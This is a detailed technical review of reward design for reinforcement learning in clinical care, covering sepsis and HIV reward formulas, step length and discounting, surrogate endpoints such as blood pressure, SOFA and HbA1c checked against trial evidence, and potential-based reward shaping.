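With log-odds, the program gets a larger reward for halving a very small risk of death than for preventing one death in every ten patients. If the goal is to save as many lives as possible, the plain difference in probability is the better match. It also has the same units as the final reward, since both measure the chance of survival.

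Log-odds do have one technical advantage. Peng and colleagues trained their model on batches with equal numbers of survivors and deaths, although only 12% of their patients died. Such training inflates the predicted risks by adding roughly the same constant to every patient's log-odds. The constant cancels when one step's log-odds are subtracted from the next's, but the inflation would not cancel in a difference between predicted risks.

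Without discounting, both formulas also give slow and fast recoveries the same total reward, because the rewards for a whole stay add up to the first predicted risk minus the last.

The quality of such a reward depends on the model. Liu and colleagues' model had an area under the curve of 0.85, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor 85% of the time. It predicted death better than SOFA did. Peng and colleagues' model classified 73.1% of test cases correctly. Peng and colleagues calculated risk only from the current measurements so that doctors could check the reward more easily, whereas Lu and colleagues used a summary of the patient's whole history.

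A model that predicts death accurately can still make a poor reward, because it learns which measurements go with death under the treatment that patients received, not which ones a doctor should change. Lu and colleagues' data included the SOFA score and past drug doses. If patients on vasopressors die more often because they are sicker, starting the drug can raise the predicted risk and so lower the reward, even if the drug is helping.

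### Rewarding the level or the change

*Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) used the negative log-odds of death as the reward at each step, without subtracting the previous step's value, so the return depends on how long the patient stays.

At a 20% risk of death, the log-odds are -1.39, so each step at that risk improves the return by 1.39 points. Over a whole stay, a program could therefore improve its return by keeping a fairly healthy patient in intensive care. For a patient at 80% risk, each step worsens the return by 1.39 points, and death would end the losses. The problem is smaller in Parbhoo and colleagues' study because their program planned only five steps (20 hours) ahead.

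Tan and colleagues' comparison includes another reward based on levels. It subtracts the patient's National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) at each step and adds a reward for the final outcome. NEWS2 combines abnormal vital signs into one number, which Tan and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A patient whose score stays at 0.5 loses 9 points over 18 steps, but only 2.5 if she dies after five. The final reward has to outweigh this 6.5-point advantage of dying early.

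Rewarding changes in a measurement avoids this, but it gives no reward for keeping a patient stable. For a chronic illness, where stability is often the aim, rewarding the measurement's level can make more sense.

### Target ranges

Parbhoo and colleagues did this for HIV. They had records of 32,960 patients, with measurements about every six months, and wanted to choose among 312 drug combinations. The reward at each visit depends on the viral load V (copies of the virus per millilitre of blood), the count C of CD4 cells, which are immune cells that the virus destroys, and the number of mutations M in the virus:

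r = -0.7 log V + 0.6 log C - 0.2 M, if the test detects the virus

r = 5 + 0.6 log C - 0.2 M, if it does not

With base-10 logarithms, the usual convention for viral load, a tenfold fall from 5,000 to 500 copies adds 0.7 points. If the test's limit is 50 copies, dropping just below it adds about 6.2, so reaching the target counts for far more than progress towards it. The bonus applies again at every visit while the viral load stays below the limit, which rewards keeping the virus suppressed and not only suppressing it once.

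In intensive care, a target range is riskier if its edges are sharp, as in the rule that gives +1 for a mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 and nothing for 69. Xu and colleagues use a smoother score when they judge candidate rewards. A measurement inside the range scores 1. Outside it, the score is

h = 1 / (1 + e^(-k(0.5 - d/w)))

where d is the distance to the nearest edge of the range, w is the width of the middle half of the recorded values, and k sets how steeply the score falls. With k = 4 and w = 20 mm Hg, a pressure of 69 scores 0.86 and a pressure of 40 scores 0.02. There is still a small jump at the edge, from 1 to 0.88, but a program can now tell a near miss from a disaster.

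Smoothing does nothing about a badly chosen range, such as 70 to 80 for a patient whose guideline target is about 65.

### Milestones in chronic disease

Patients with high blood pressure or diabetes may take months to reach their target, and some never do. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, propose rewarding three milestones on the way, each of them once:

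r = w₁ × [first clear improvement] + w₂ × [intermediate goal] + w₃ × [disease under control] - cost of the action

For high blood pressure, a clear improvement is a drop in systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) of at least 15 mm Hg. The intermediate goal can be a move to a milder stage of the disease or reaching the full dose of a drug. Control means staying below 130/80 for a set period. The last reward term covers the burden of each action on patients, clinicians and the clinic.

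Singh and colleagues estimate how often a program would receive a positive reward under different designs:

| What the designer rewards | Positive rewards per patient-year |
|---|---|
| Survival only | About 0.01 |
| Disease control only | About 0.2 |
| Three milestones | About 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Milestones and other changes of state, with home monitoring | About 5 to 30 |

These figures come from assumptions about a typical clinic, where half of the patients improve clearly within a year and a fifth reach control. Those two milestones alone give 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 rewards per patient-year. The estimates are good evidence that survival is too rare a signal to be a practical reward for a blood pressure program, since it would provide only about one signal per 100 patient-years. However, they measure only how often a reward arrives, not whether it favors treatments that help patients.

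Singh and colleagues base their reward weights on ACCESS, a US Medicare payment scheme due to start in July 2026. Clinics earn its outcome payment if at least half of their patients reach either a minimum improvement or full control. Singh and colleagues infer that improvement and control should have roughly equal weights, and argue that this makes the reward more credible than one that researchers invented. But a clinic gains nothing more when a patient who has already reached the minimum improvement goes on to reach control. The payment rule therefore does not support a separate bonus for control, and a payer's contract is not evidence about what patients value.

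Rewarding each milestone only once also has a drawback, since a patient keeps her points even if her blood pressure rises again after she has reached control. Singh and colleagues define such relapses and suggest rewards for further changes of state, but the basic formula does not include them.

They tested their framework only on simulated patients. They compared ways of weighting data from more and less capable clinicians but used the same reward throughout, so they did not test whether milestones work better than another reward.

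### Rewards learned from records

A program can also infer the reward from data through inverse reinforcement learning, by looking for a reward under which the doctors' recorded decisions would have been good ones. Tan and colleagues point out that the classical version assumes those decisions were close to optimal, which fits poorly with the aim of improving on them.

Their own method starts from the five grades that a language model gave to patients' discharge summaries. It then looks for a function that assigns points to each state and treatment so that patients with better grades collect more points in total. If R_A and R_B are the totals for patients A and B, the assumed probability that A had the better course is

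P(A better than B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

With totals of 3 and 1, this probability is 88%. Training adjusts the function to make the recorded rankings more probable. Pairs get more weight when their grades are far apart and when both summaries contain a lot of information about sepsis treatment.

The grades seem reliable. Three clinicians graded 150 summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.910 and 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). On test patients, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the grades. When Tan and colleagues trained the reward on shuffled grades instead, it had almost no relation to any outcome.

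These results show that the total rewards are sensible, but not that the function rewards the right steps. Nobody graded individual steps, so the function has to learn which ones were good from the patients who share them. It also scores the drug dose directly. In patients with a SOFA score below 5, it gave lower rewards for higher doses of either drug. Unnecessary treatment may well harm such patients, but those who received high doses may also have been sicker than their scores indicated. In that case, the reward has the same bias that affects policies learned from survival.

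The last stage of the method has a further problem. After training, Tan and colleagues clip extreme values and pass each step's reward through tanh to keep it between -1 and 1. This preserves the order of individual steps but not the order of totals. Suppose one patient's two steps have raw rewards of 3 and 0, and another's have 1 and 1. Their totals are 3 and 2, but after a plain tanh they become 1.0 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking that the function learned.

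### Rewards written by a language model

Xu and colleagues had a language model write the reward as computer code. They first gave it statistics on each measurement, such as how often it was missing and how strongly it correlated with death and with treatment. The model chose the important measurements in repeated runs, a majority vote settled the list, and clinicians checked it. The model then wrote several candidate rewards of the form

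r = γΦ(next state) - Φ(current state) - λ × (cost of treatment)

Here Φ is a health score, and λ sets how much the treatment's intensity counts against it. The health score is a weighted sum over the chosen measurements. Each measurement contributes its closeness to normal multiplied by a freshness factor, which shrinks as the measurement gets older. The whole score also declines with time, to discourage needlessly long stays.

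The freshness factor addresses a weakness of other rewards, which treat a 12-hour-old lactate as if it were current. But it also creates rewards unrelated to treatment. Suppose a patient's lactate contributes 0.8 when it is new and 0.4 when it is 12 hours old. Ignoring discounting, the program loses 0.4 points over those 12 hours if nobody repeats the test, and regains them if a doctor then orders another test and the result is the same. In the sepsis task, the program controls only fluids and vasopressors, so the credit for the new test goes to whichever of these the patient was receiving then.

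To choose among the candidates, Xu and colleagues calculated how well each one's totals correlated with good outcomes, recent measurements, and improvement at low doses, then picked the one with the best compromise. Their measure of a good outcome combines survival with the share of steps at which the SOFA score stayed close to its value on admission. The formula for this share uses the absolute difference between the two scores, although they describe it as a check for rising scores. A patient whose score improves from 10 to 3 therefore does no better on this part than one whose score worsens from 10 to 17.

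Automating the work this way saves a designer from picking coefficients by hand and makes it easy to try many formulas. The designer still has to choose the criteria for selecting a formula, and a mistake like this one is harder to notice there than in the coefficients.

### How the length of a step changes the reward

All these formulas give points per step, so their meaning depends on how long a step is. The same is true of the discount factor. At 0.99 per step, a final reward five days away keeps 74% of its weight if steps last four hours, but only 30% if they last one hour.

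A designer who wants the same discounting per hour has to convert the factor:

new γ = old γ^(new step length / old step length)

Going from four-hour to one-hour steps, 0.99 becomes 0.99^(1/4), or about 0.9975, and the final reward again keeps 74% after five days.

No such conversion works for the intermediate rewards, because their parts change by different amounts. The table shows Raghu and colleagues' formula applied to the same events at two step lengths, assuming that staff measure everything at each step. Only the last row includes discounting, at 0.99 per step.

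| Event | Four-hour steps | One-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA stays at 8 for 72 hours | -0.45 | -1.80 |
| SOFA falls by one point (change term only) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Lactate falls steadily from 4 to 3 in four hours | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Lactate falls steadily from 8 to 4 in four hours | 2.00 | 6.09 |
| Survival after five days, as valued at the first decision | 11.1 | 4.5 |

Survival is worth more than five times as much as the rapid fall in lactate when steps last four hours, but less than the fall in lactate when they last one hour. Shortening the steps without changing the formula would therefore train a program toward a different goal.

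Shorter steps still have advantages. Lu and colleagues note that doctors treating sepsis make decisions more often than every four hours. With shorter steps, the recorded state is closer to what the doctor saw when choosing the treatment, and the policy can respond sooner. Long steps can reverse cause and effect if a blood pressure taken after a drug is given ends up in the state that supposedly led to the drug. Lu and colleagues prevented this by moving such measurements into the next step. But shorter steps make the policy more flexible, and a more flexible policy needs more data to learn reliably. Lu and colleagues also found that varying either the step length or the reward in their own system considerably changed the recommended treatments.

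### Comparing four step lengths

Sun and Tang compared one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps on 18,377 intensive care stays, keeping the patients and the training procedure the same. They defined fluid doses per hour so that a dose level meant the same thing at each step length. The reward was +100 for survival and 0 for death. Since they did not discount when scoring the policies, an estimated return of 95 means an estimated survival rate of 95%. The clinicians' return was 94.09.

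A policy that decides every hour is hard to compare with one that decides every eight hours, so Sun and Tang tested each policy on data at all four step lengths. When the data had shorter steps than the policy, they repeated each dose until the policy's next decision. When the data had longer steps, they assumed that the policy's first dose in each step continued for the whole step. This assumption puts short-step policies at a disadvantage because it prevents them from changing the dose within a step.

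The table shows results for the more stable of the two training methods, which used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. Each cell gives the estimated survival rate in per cent, with the effective sample size in brackets.

| Policy's step | 1-hour data | 2-hour data | 4-hour data | 8-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
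| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour policies did best overall. They discount the 97.6 in the first column because its effective sample was small. But on four-hour data, the first three policies are practically tied. The pattern changed when Sun and Tang trained a neural network alongside the policy to imitate the clinicians, and the four-hour policy had the highest score on eight-hour data.

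The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. Only one of the 16 confidence intervals behind the table lies entirely above the clinicians' 94.09, by 0.03 points. It is for the two-hour policy on one-hour data, where the effective sample size is 47. Among 47 patients, the clinicians' death rate would mean about three deaths, and the policy's score slightly fewer than two. The results are a reason to stop treating four hours as the default, but they are not strong evidence for any particular alternative.

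Sun and Tang trained every policy with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so changing the step length also changed how quickly rewards were discounted over time. In their longest records, which cover 80 hours, the discounted value of survival at the first decision was 45 points for the one-hour policy, 82 for the four-hour policy and 90 for the eight-hour policy. Some of the differences between the policies may therefore come from how heavily distant outcomes were discounted, rather than from how often the policies could act.

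## Checking whether a measurement can stand in for the outcome

Lactate, blood pressure and the SOFA score all help doctors predict which patients will die. But a measurement is a safe reward only if the treatments that improve it also improve survival.

Clinical researchers face the same problem. Measuring a treatment's effect on deaths takes many patients and a long time, so trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to the patient. For example, an invented trial in septic shock compares two new drugs with standard care, and its surrogate is whether a patient reaches her blood pressure target.

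| Group | Reached the target | Deaths among those who reached it | Deaths among those who missed it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | 50% | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Drug A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| Drug B | 80% | 35% | 65% | 41% |

In all three groups, patients who miss the blood pressure target are 30 percentage points more likely to die than those who reach it, so blood pressure predicts death equally well in each. A reward for reaching the target would also give the two drugs the same score. But drug A prevents 9 deaths per 100 patients, while drug B causes 6. Drug B also strains the heart, which adds 15 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

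### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a definition that rules out blood pressure as a surrogate for drug B. A measurement qualifies only if a test of whether the treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently. To make this checkable, he required that once a researcher knows the history of a patient's measurements, her treatment adds no further information about her risk of death. In symbols, with h for the death rate at time t, S for the measurements up to then and x for the treatment:

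h(t | S, x) = h(t | S)

Drug A meets this condition. Among patients who reach the target, 20% die with drug A and 20% with standard care, and the death rates also match among patients who miss it. Drug B fails the condition because 35% of its patients who reach the target die, compared with 20% under standard care.

Prentice also requires that the measurement predict the outcome, and that the treatment's effects on the measurement not cancel out in a way that leaves the average risk unchanged.

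The definition of a surrogate always refers to particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. A reward designer who has validated lactate or blood pressure would therefore need to check it again after adding a drug to the program's list of actions.

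In the ideal case, as *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes it, the treatment's whole effect on survival passes through the surrogate: treatment → measurement → survival. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints a diagram of four ways in which reality can differ. Each has its own consequence for a reward:

| Causal paths | Consequence for a reward |
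|---|---|
| Disease → measurement, and separately disease → death; the treatment changes only the measurement | The program earns points for correcting a sign of the disease |
| Treatment → measurement → survival, but the disease also kills in other ways | The treatment helps less than the points suggest |
| Treatment → survival by a path that bypasses the measurement | A treatment that saves lives earns nothing |
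| Treatment → measurement → survival, but also treatment → side effect → death | The program can earn points for a treatment that kills |

### Better measurements, more deaths

Drug B closely resembles a real drug, 546C88. In septic shock the body makes too much nitric oxide, which relaxes the arteries and lowers blood pressure. The drug blocks the enzyme that produces nitric oxide. *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor* (Watson, Grover and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial in which 312 patients received either 546C88 or a placebo. Doctors adjusted the infusion to keep mean arterial pressure at 70 mm Hg while they tried to withdraw other vasopressors. Both groups held a median pressure of at least 70 mm Hg, and the 546C88 group needed less of the other vasopressors. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* (Verghis, Blackwood and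 colleagues, 2023) reports that the 546C88 group also did significantly better on the resolution of shock at 72 hours.

The next trial, *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (López and colleagues, 2004), measured survival in 797 patients across 124 intensive care units, with a pressure target of 70 to 90. It stopped early after its safety board reviewed the data. By day 28, 259 of the 439 patients on the drug had died (59%), compared with 174 of the 358 on placebo (49%), or about one extra death for every ten patients treated.

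The smaller trial's measurements suggest a reason. The drug tightened the arteries, but the heart pumped less blood and the tissues received less oxygen. Blood pressure is roughly flow times resistance, so if resistance rises 25% and flow falls 20%, pressure stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) even though the organs get less blood. Watson and colleagues saw the fall in flow but reported "no substantive untoward consequences" from it. In the larger trial, cardiovascular deaths made up a higher proportion of deaths in the drug group than in the control group.

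A reward based only on blood pressure would have scored Watson and colleagues' two groups about equally, since doctors brought both to the target pressure. Adding a penalty for vasopressor use would have favoured 546C88 if the designer had not counted the new drug as a vasopressor.

Early oxygen readings can also mislead as a stand-in for survival in ventilated patients. The ARDS Network's *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reports a trial that randomly assigned 861 patients with acute lung injury or its severe form, acute respiratory distress syndrome, to an initial breath size of 12 or 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight (840 or 420 mL at 70 kg). The larger breaths gave better oxygenation in the first days, but 39.8% of the patients who received them died, compared with 31.0% of those given smaller breaths. The smaller-breath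 group also spent more days off the ventilator. Large breaths can injure the lungs by stretching them, and early oxygen readings do not show that damage.

VentAI, the ventilation system that learned from 90-day survival, chooses breath size, so an extra reward for blood oxygen could have pushed it toward the treatment that did worse in this trial. VentAI also chooses the pressure left in the lungs after each breath. *Setting the optimal positive end-expiratory pressure*, a review, cites multiple studies in which higher pressures improved oxygenation but made no difference to mortality. In those cases, the extra reward would favor higher pressures without improving survival.

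A designer might hope to avoid such failures by checking that a treatment works on each patient's own measurements. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did this before randomizing anyone. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, so the trial tested whether suppressing those beats would save lives. First, 2,309 patients tried up to three drugs (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only the 1,727 whose extra beats subsided were then randomly assigned to the drug that had suppressed them or to a placebo.

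Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The drugs had suppressed extra beats in all these patients, so a program rewarded for that suppression would have counted them all as successes and continued the drugs.

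The case of blood glucose is less clear. To reward a program for keeping glucose in range, someone first has to choose the range. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (2008) reports on ACCORD, a trial of 10,251 patients at high cardiovascular risk. The trial compared a target HbA1c below 6.0% with a target between 7.0% and 7.9%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous months. After a year the median levels were 6.4% and 7.5%, so the intensive treatment had lowered HbA1c as intended. But 257 patients (about 5%) died in the intensive group, compared with 203 (about 4%) in the standard group.

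The 95% confidence interval for the relative death rate runs from 1.01 to 1.46, so it barely excludes equal death rates. According to a later NEJM Journal Watch summary, few of the deaths were attributed to low blood sugar, so the cause is unclear. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis that adjusts for patients who switched treatment, states the opposite conclusion in its title. Its result deserves less weight than the randomized comparison because the adjustment depends on a model of what would have happened without the switches.

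Epidemiological studies linking HbA1c to cardiovascular events prompted the ACCORD trial. A reward designer who consulted only such studies would have had good reason to reward the trial's lower HbA1c target.

### Organ failure scores across 87 trials

These trials are well known because their results were alarming, so they cannot show how often a measurement misleads. Estimating that requires collecting trials regardless of their results. De Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017) did this for the SOFA score in *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, and found 87 usable intensive care trials that reported both SOFA and deaths.

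The researchers plotted each trial as a point, with the difference in SOFA between the treatment groups, measured in standard deviations, on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the odds ratio for death on the vertical axis. They then fitted a line, giving more weight to trials with more precise mortality results. A steep line with little scatter would mean that a treatment's effect on SOFA predicts its effect on survival well.

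The result depended on how the trials reported the SOFA score. Some gave the score on a fixed day, such as day 3. Others gave the change from the start of the trial to either a fixed day or the patient's worst score.

| Score reported | Trials | Slope (95% interval) | Share of mortality effects explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (-0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
| Change from the start, all trials | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |
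| Change up to a fixed day | 18 | 0.74 | 35% |
| Change up to the worst score | 7 | 0.54 | 9% |

This is the best evidence for an intermediate reward based on SOFA, and it supports rewarding changes in the score. Without discounting, such rewards add up to the first score minus the last, as they do for predicted risk. That total differs from the change up to a fixed day only in when the last score is taken.

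The gap between 3% for the fixed-day score and 32% for the change in score is odd. Randomization gives the groups similar starting scores on average, so the difference between groups on day 3 should be close to the difference in their change by day 3. Chance imbalances at the start could separate the two in small trials, and the median trial here had only 64 patients. But when de Grooth and colleagues added the starting difference to the fixed-day analysis, the explained share fell to 1%. Part of the gap may arise because different trials reported different scores. The intervals for the two slopes also overlap widely. However, the fixed-day score performed even worse in the larger and better-conducted trials, so small or weak trials are a less likely explanation for its poor performance.

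A one-point difference in the change in SOFA corresponds to an odds ratio for death of about 1.3, not the 2 given by De Grooth and colleagues. Their slope of 0.70 is per standard deviation, and the average standard deviation was 2.64 points, so the odds ratio for one point is e^(0.70/2.64). Starting from a mortality of 28%, the median in these trials, an improvement of one point would then go with a mortality of about 23%, rather than 16%.

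At best, the change in SOFA explains about a third of the treatment effects on mortality. *Validity of the total SOFA score in patients ≥ 80 years old* compares this with the 85% that the US Food and Drug Administration expects of surrogates in cancer trials. The figure is also an average across very different treatments, including drugs, devices and nutrition. By Prentice's definition, it cannot validate SOFA for vasopressor doses, which raise the score directly.

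Average SOFA scores also depend on how researchers count patients who die. Suppose eight patients have a score of 6 and two have a score of 16, for an average of 8. If the two sickest die, the average improves to 6 when researchers leave them out and worsens to 9.6 when they count each death as 24. De Grooth and colleagues found that researchers in only a minority of trials explained how they had counted deaths. A designer who compares policies by their patients' average SOFA score also has to choose how to count deaths.

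### Running the check on blood pressure

Suppose a designer wants to reward higher blood pressure in a program that doses norepinephrine and fluids in septic shock. The 546C88 trials do not settle the matter, because they tested a different drug. They do show which side effects to look for. The first step is to draw the paths from each treatment to survival:

- norepinephrine → tighter arteries → higher pressure → better blood supply to the organs → survival
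- norepinephrine → tighter arteries → harder work for the heart → less blood flow → organ damage
- fluid → fuller circulation → higher pressure → better blood supply to the organs → survival
- fluid → fluid build-up in the lungs and tissues → organ damage

A reward for pressure covers the first and third paths but misses the harm in the other two. The designer could add measurements of blood flow and fluid balance, but each would need its own check.

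The next step is to look for trials that randomly assigned similar patients to a higher or lower blood pressure target, used the same drugs to reach it, and counted deaths. If the higher target raised pressure and reduced deaths, this supports rewarding higher pressure within the range tested. A trial comparing 65 with 80 mm Hg, for example, does not show whether raising a pressure of 50 helps. If deaths did not change, the reward should stop increasing at the lower target. If deaths rose, rewarding pressures above that target would be dangerous.

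Such evidence requires large trials. If 49% of patients die at the lower target, as in López and colleagues' placebo group, a trial needs about 1,560 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 44%. De Grooth and colleagues calculate that 110 per group are enough to detect a one-point difference in the change in SOFA, which explains the appeal of surrogates. One pressure trial would also supply only one point on a graph like theirs, and it takes several to see whether the relation is consistent. Even then, the trials would have tested targets that doctors maintained over hours or days, while the program is rewarded for changes within a single step.

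Designers will often find that nobody has checked whether a measurement can stand in for the outcome. Verghis and colleagues counted 294 separate outcomes other than mortality and quality of life in 58 critical care studies, and they say the surrogates among them urgently need validation.

Patient records can rule out a poor candidate, though they can't replace the missing trials. If blood pressure did not predict death among otherwise similar patients, there would be little reason to use it as a reward. Records also show how often staff take a measurement, which matters more for lactate than for blood pressure. Prentice warns that comparisons need extra work when the share of missing measurements differs between treatments, and doctors may order more lactate tests for the patients who worry them.

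Records cannot establish that raising blood pressure causes patients to live longer. A designer could apply Prentice's test to the records by checking whether the dose still predicts death among patients with the same blood pressure. But sicker patients get higher doses, so a harmless drug could fail the test. A harmful drug could also pass if doctors mostly gave it to patients who were stronger in ways the database does not record. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistic can confirm that a database contains every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. Clinicians have to judge that from their knowledge of the disease.

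Prentice's test can give the wrong answer even in a randomized trial, because researchers randomize the drug and not the blood pressure it produces. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses this problem, which arises when something else affects both the measurement and the outcome. Frailty, for example, can both lower a patient's blood pressure and shorten her life. Suppose a harmless drug raises blood pressure enough for some frail patients to reach a target they would otherwise have missed. The patients who reach the target on the drug are then frailer than those who reach it without the drug, and more of them die. Someone applying the test would wrongly conclude that the drug does harm in some way other than through blood pressure. Comparing whole groups across several trials, as de Grooth and colleagues did, avoids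 this particular error because it does not split the groups by a measurement taken after treatment began.

If there are no trials, or their results are discouraging, the designer can still include blood pressure in the state without rewarding the program for it. The program can then use low pressure to recognize a patient in danger, and learn from the final outcome which treatments help her.

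## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the best policy

A designer who doubts that a measurement can stand in for survival can still use it to speed up learning. The program earns points when the measurement improves and loses them when it worsens, and a correction at the end of the patient's course makes the total of these points the same under every policy. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that intermediate rewards built this way leave the best policy unchanged.

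Their result explains some earlier failures. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

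### The theorem and its proof

The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), which researchers call a potential. It can be the predicted chance of survival, the lactate level with a minus sign, or any other number that depends only on the state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

The program then learns from R + F, where R is the original reward. By the theorem, a policy is best under R + F exactly when it is best under R, for any choice of score.

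To prove it, add up the extra rewards over a course of three steps, discounting each as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) - Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) - Φ(s₀) after N steps. The starting score Φ(s₀) does not depend on the policy. If the final score is zero, the extra rewards add the same amount, -Φ(s₀), to every policy's return, so the policy with the highest return stays the same.

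Two invented patients each start with a lactate of 4. The score is -2 × lactate during treatment and zero at the end, and there is no discounting. The final reward is ±15, as in Raghu and colleagues' sepsis study.

| | Lactate 4, 2, 1, then discharge | Lactate 4, 8, 12, then death |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward, first step | +4 | -8 |
| Extra reward, second step | +2 | -8 |
| Extra reward, last step | +2 | +24 |
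| Sum of extra rewards | +8 | +8 |
| Final-outcome reward | +15 | -15 |
| Return | +23 | -7 |

The returns differ by 30 points, as they would without the lactate rewards, but some of the feedback comes earlier. The program loses 8 points on the first step of the second patient's course, which provides some evidence about that treatment long before she dies.

The 24 points at the moment of death only return the 16 points that the program lost while lactate was rising, plus the 8 that the survivor's course also earned. A designer might want to delete them because they look absurd, but without the extra reward on the last step, the gap between the two patients would be 52 points and would depend on their last lactate measurements.

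The same cancellation works from any later state, so the value of each treatment in a state falls by that state's score:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) - Φ(s)

If norepinephrine is worth 49.4 in a state with a score of 40, shaping lowers its value to 9.4 and lowers the values of the other 24 treatments in that state by 40 as well. Klassen points out that the same drop applies to the values of any policy, not only the best one. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best before shaping still falls 2 points short afterwards.

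### A patient who keeps relapsing

Suppose a patient is either unstable, with a score of 0, or stable, with a score of 1, and γ is 0.99. A designer gives 1 point for each recovery and subtracts nothing for a relapse. A policy under which the patient repeatedly recovers and relapses then earns a point on every second step. Over 72 hours, with four-hour steps, that adds up to nine points, or 8.3 after discounting. A policy under which the patient recovers on the first step and stays stable earns 1 point.

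With the difference form, a recovery earns 0.99 × 1 - 0 = 0.99. A relapse one step later earns 0.99 × 0 - 1 = -1, which is discounted to -0.99, so the two rewards add up to zero.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common overstatement that a loop earns no extra reward at all. If a stable patient relapses and then recovers, the extra reward totals -1 + 0.99 × 0.99, or about -0.02. A patient who stays stable for those two steps also gets about -0.02, at about -0.01 per step. The extra reward is therefore the same in both cases, and only the original reward can make relapsing worse than staying stable.

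Riachi and colleagues note that neither Raghu and colleagues' reward nor Peng and colleagues' reward fits the required form. Peng and colleagues' reward comes close, since it subtracts one log-odds of death from another, but it leaves out the factor γ. In the two-state example, that omission would give the program 1 - 0.99 = 0.01 points per loop. The error is small and disappears if the program learns without discounting.

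### Testing the sepsis reward

Raghu and colleagues' lactate term departs much further from the form. It applies tanh to the change in lactate, so one large change counts for less than two small ones that add up to the same amount. Here are three courses that start and end at a lactate of 2, without discounting:

| Lactate at successive steps | Rewards from the lactate term | Total |
|---|---|---|
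| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3, 2 | -1.93, +1.52, +1.52 | +1.12 |
| 2, 3, 4, 2 | -1.52, -1.52, +1.93 | -1.12 |

The highest total goes to the patient whose lactate suddenly doubles and then slowly comes down. Any doctor would prefer the first course.

Survival and death differ by 30 points in this reward, so 1.12 points equal a 3.7 percentage point increase in the chance of survival. A policy that caused one such spike in every patient could result in three more deaths per hundred patients and still score higher than a policy that kept lactate steady. The records cover 18 steps, enough for six spikes. Six spikes would add 6.7 points, as much as saving 22 more patients per hundred.

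Six spikes is a worst case. The program controls only fluids and vasopressors, and probably no one could steer a patient's lactate that precisely with them, although catecholamines can raise it. This reward may also have the same best policy as survival alone. Ng and colleagues proved a converse to their theorem, but Bahrpeyma stresses that it shows only that no other form of intermediate reward preserves the best policy for every way in which states might follow from actions. Another form can still preserve it for particular patients and drugs. But to know whether it does, the designer would have to know how patients respond to treatment, which is what the program is supposed to find out.

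A designer can fix this by capping the lactate level instead of the change in lactate. For example, the designer can use a score of -2 × lactate, count any lactate value above 10 as 10, and then take differences of that score. With γ = 0.99, all three courses in the table then earn 0.12 points. The designer also has less reason to worry that large changes will outweigh the final reward, because the extra rewards add the same total whatever the policy does.

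### Where the record stops

The proof requires a score of zero at the end, and this is probably the condition that designers most often miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that otherwise the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on which ending the program's decisions led to. In the paper's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a score of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a score of 10. A program that moves to the first gets 1,000γ, and one that moves to the second gets 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the program chooses the ending with a reward of 0.

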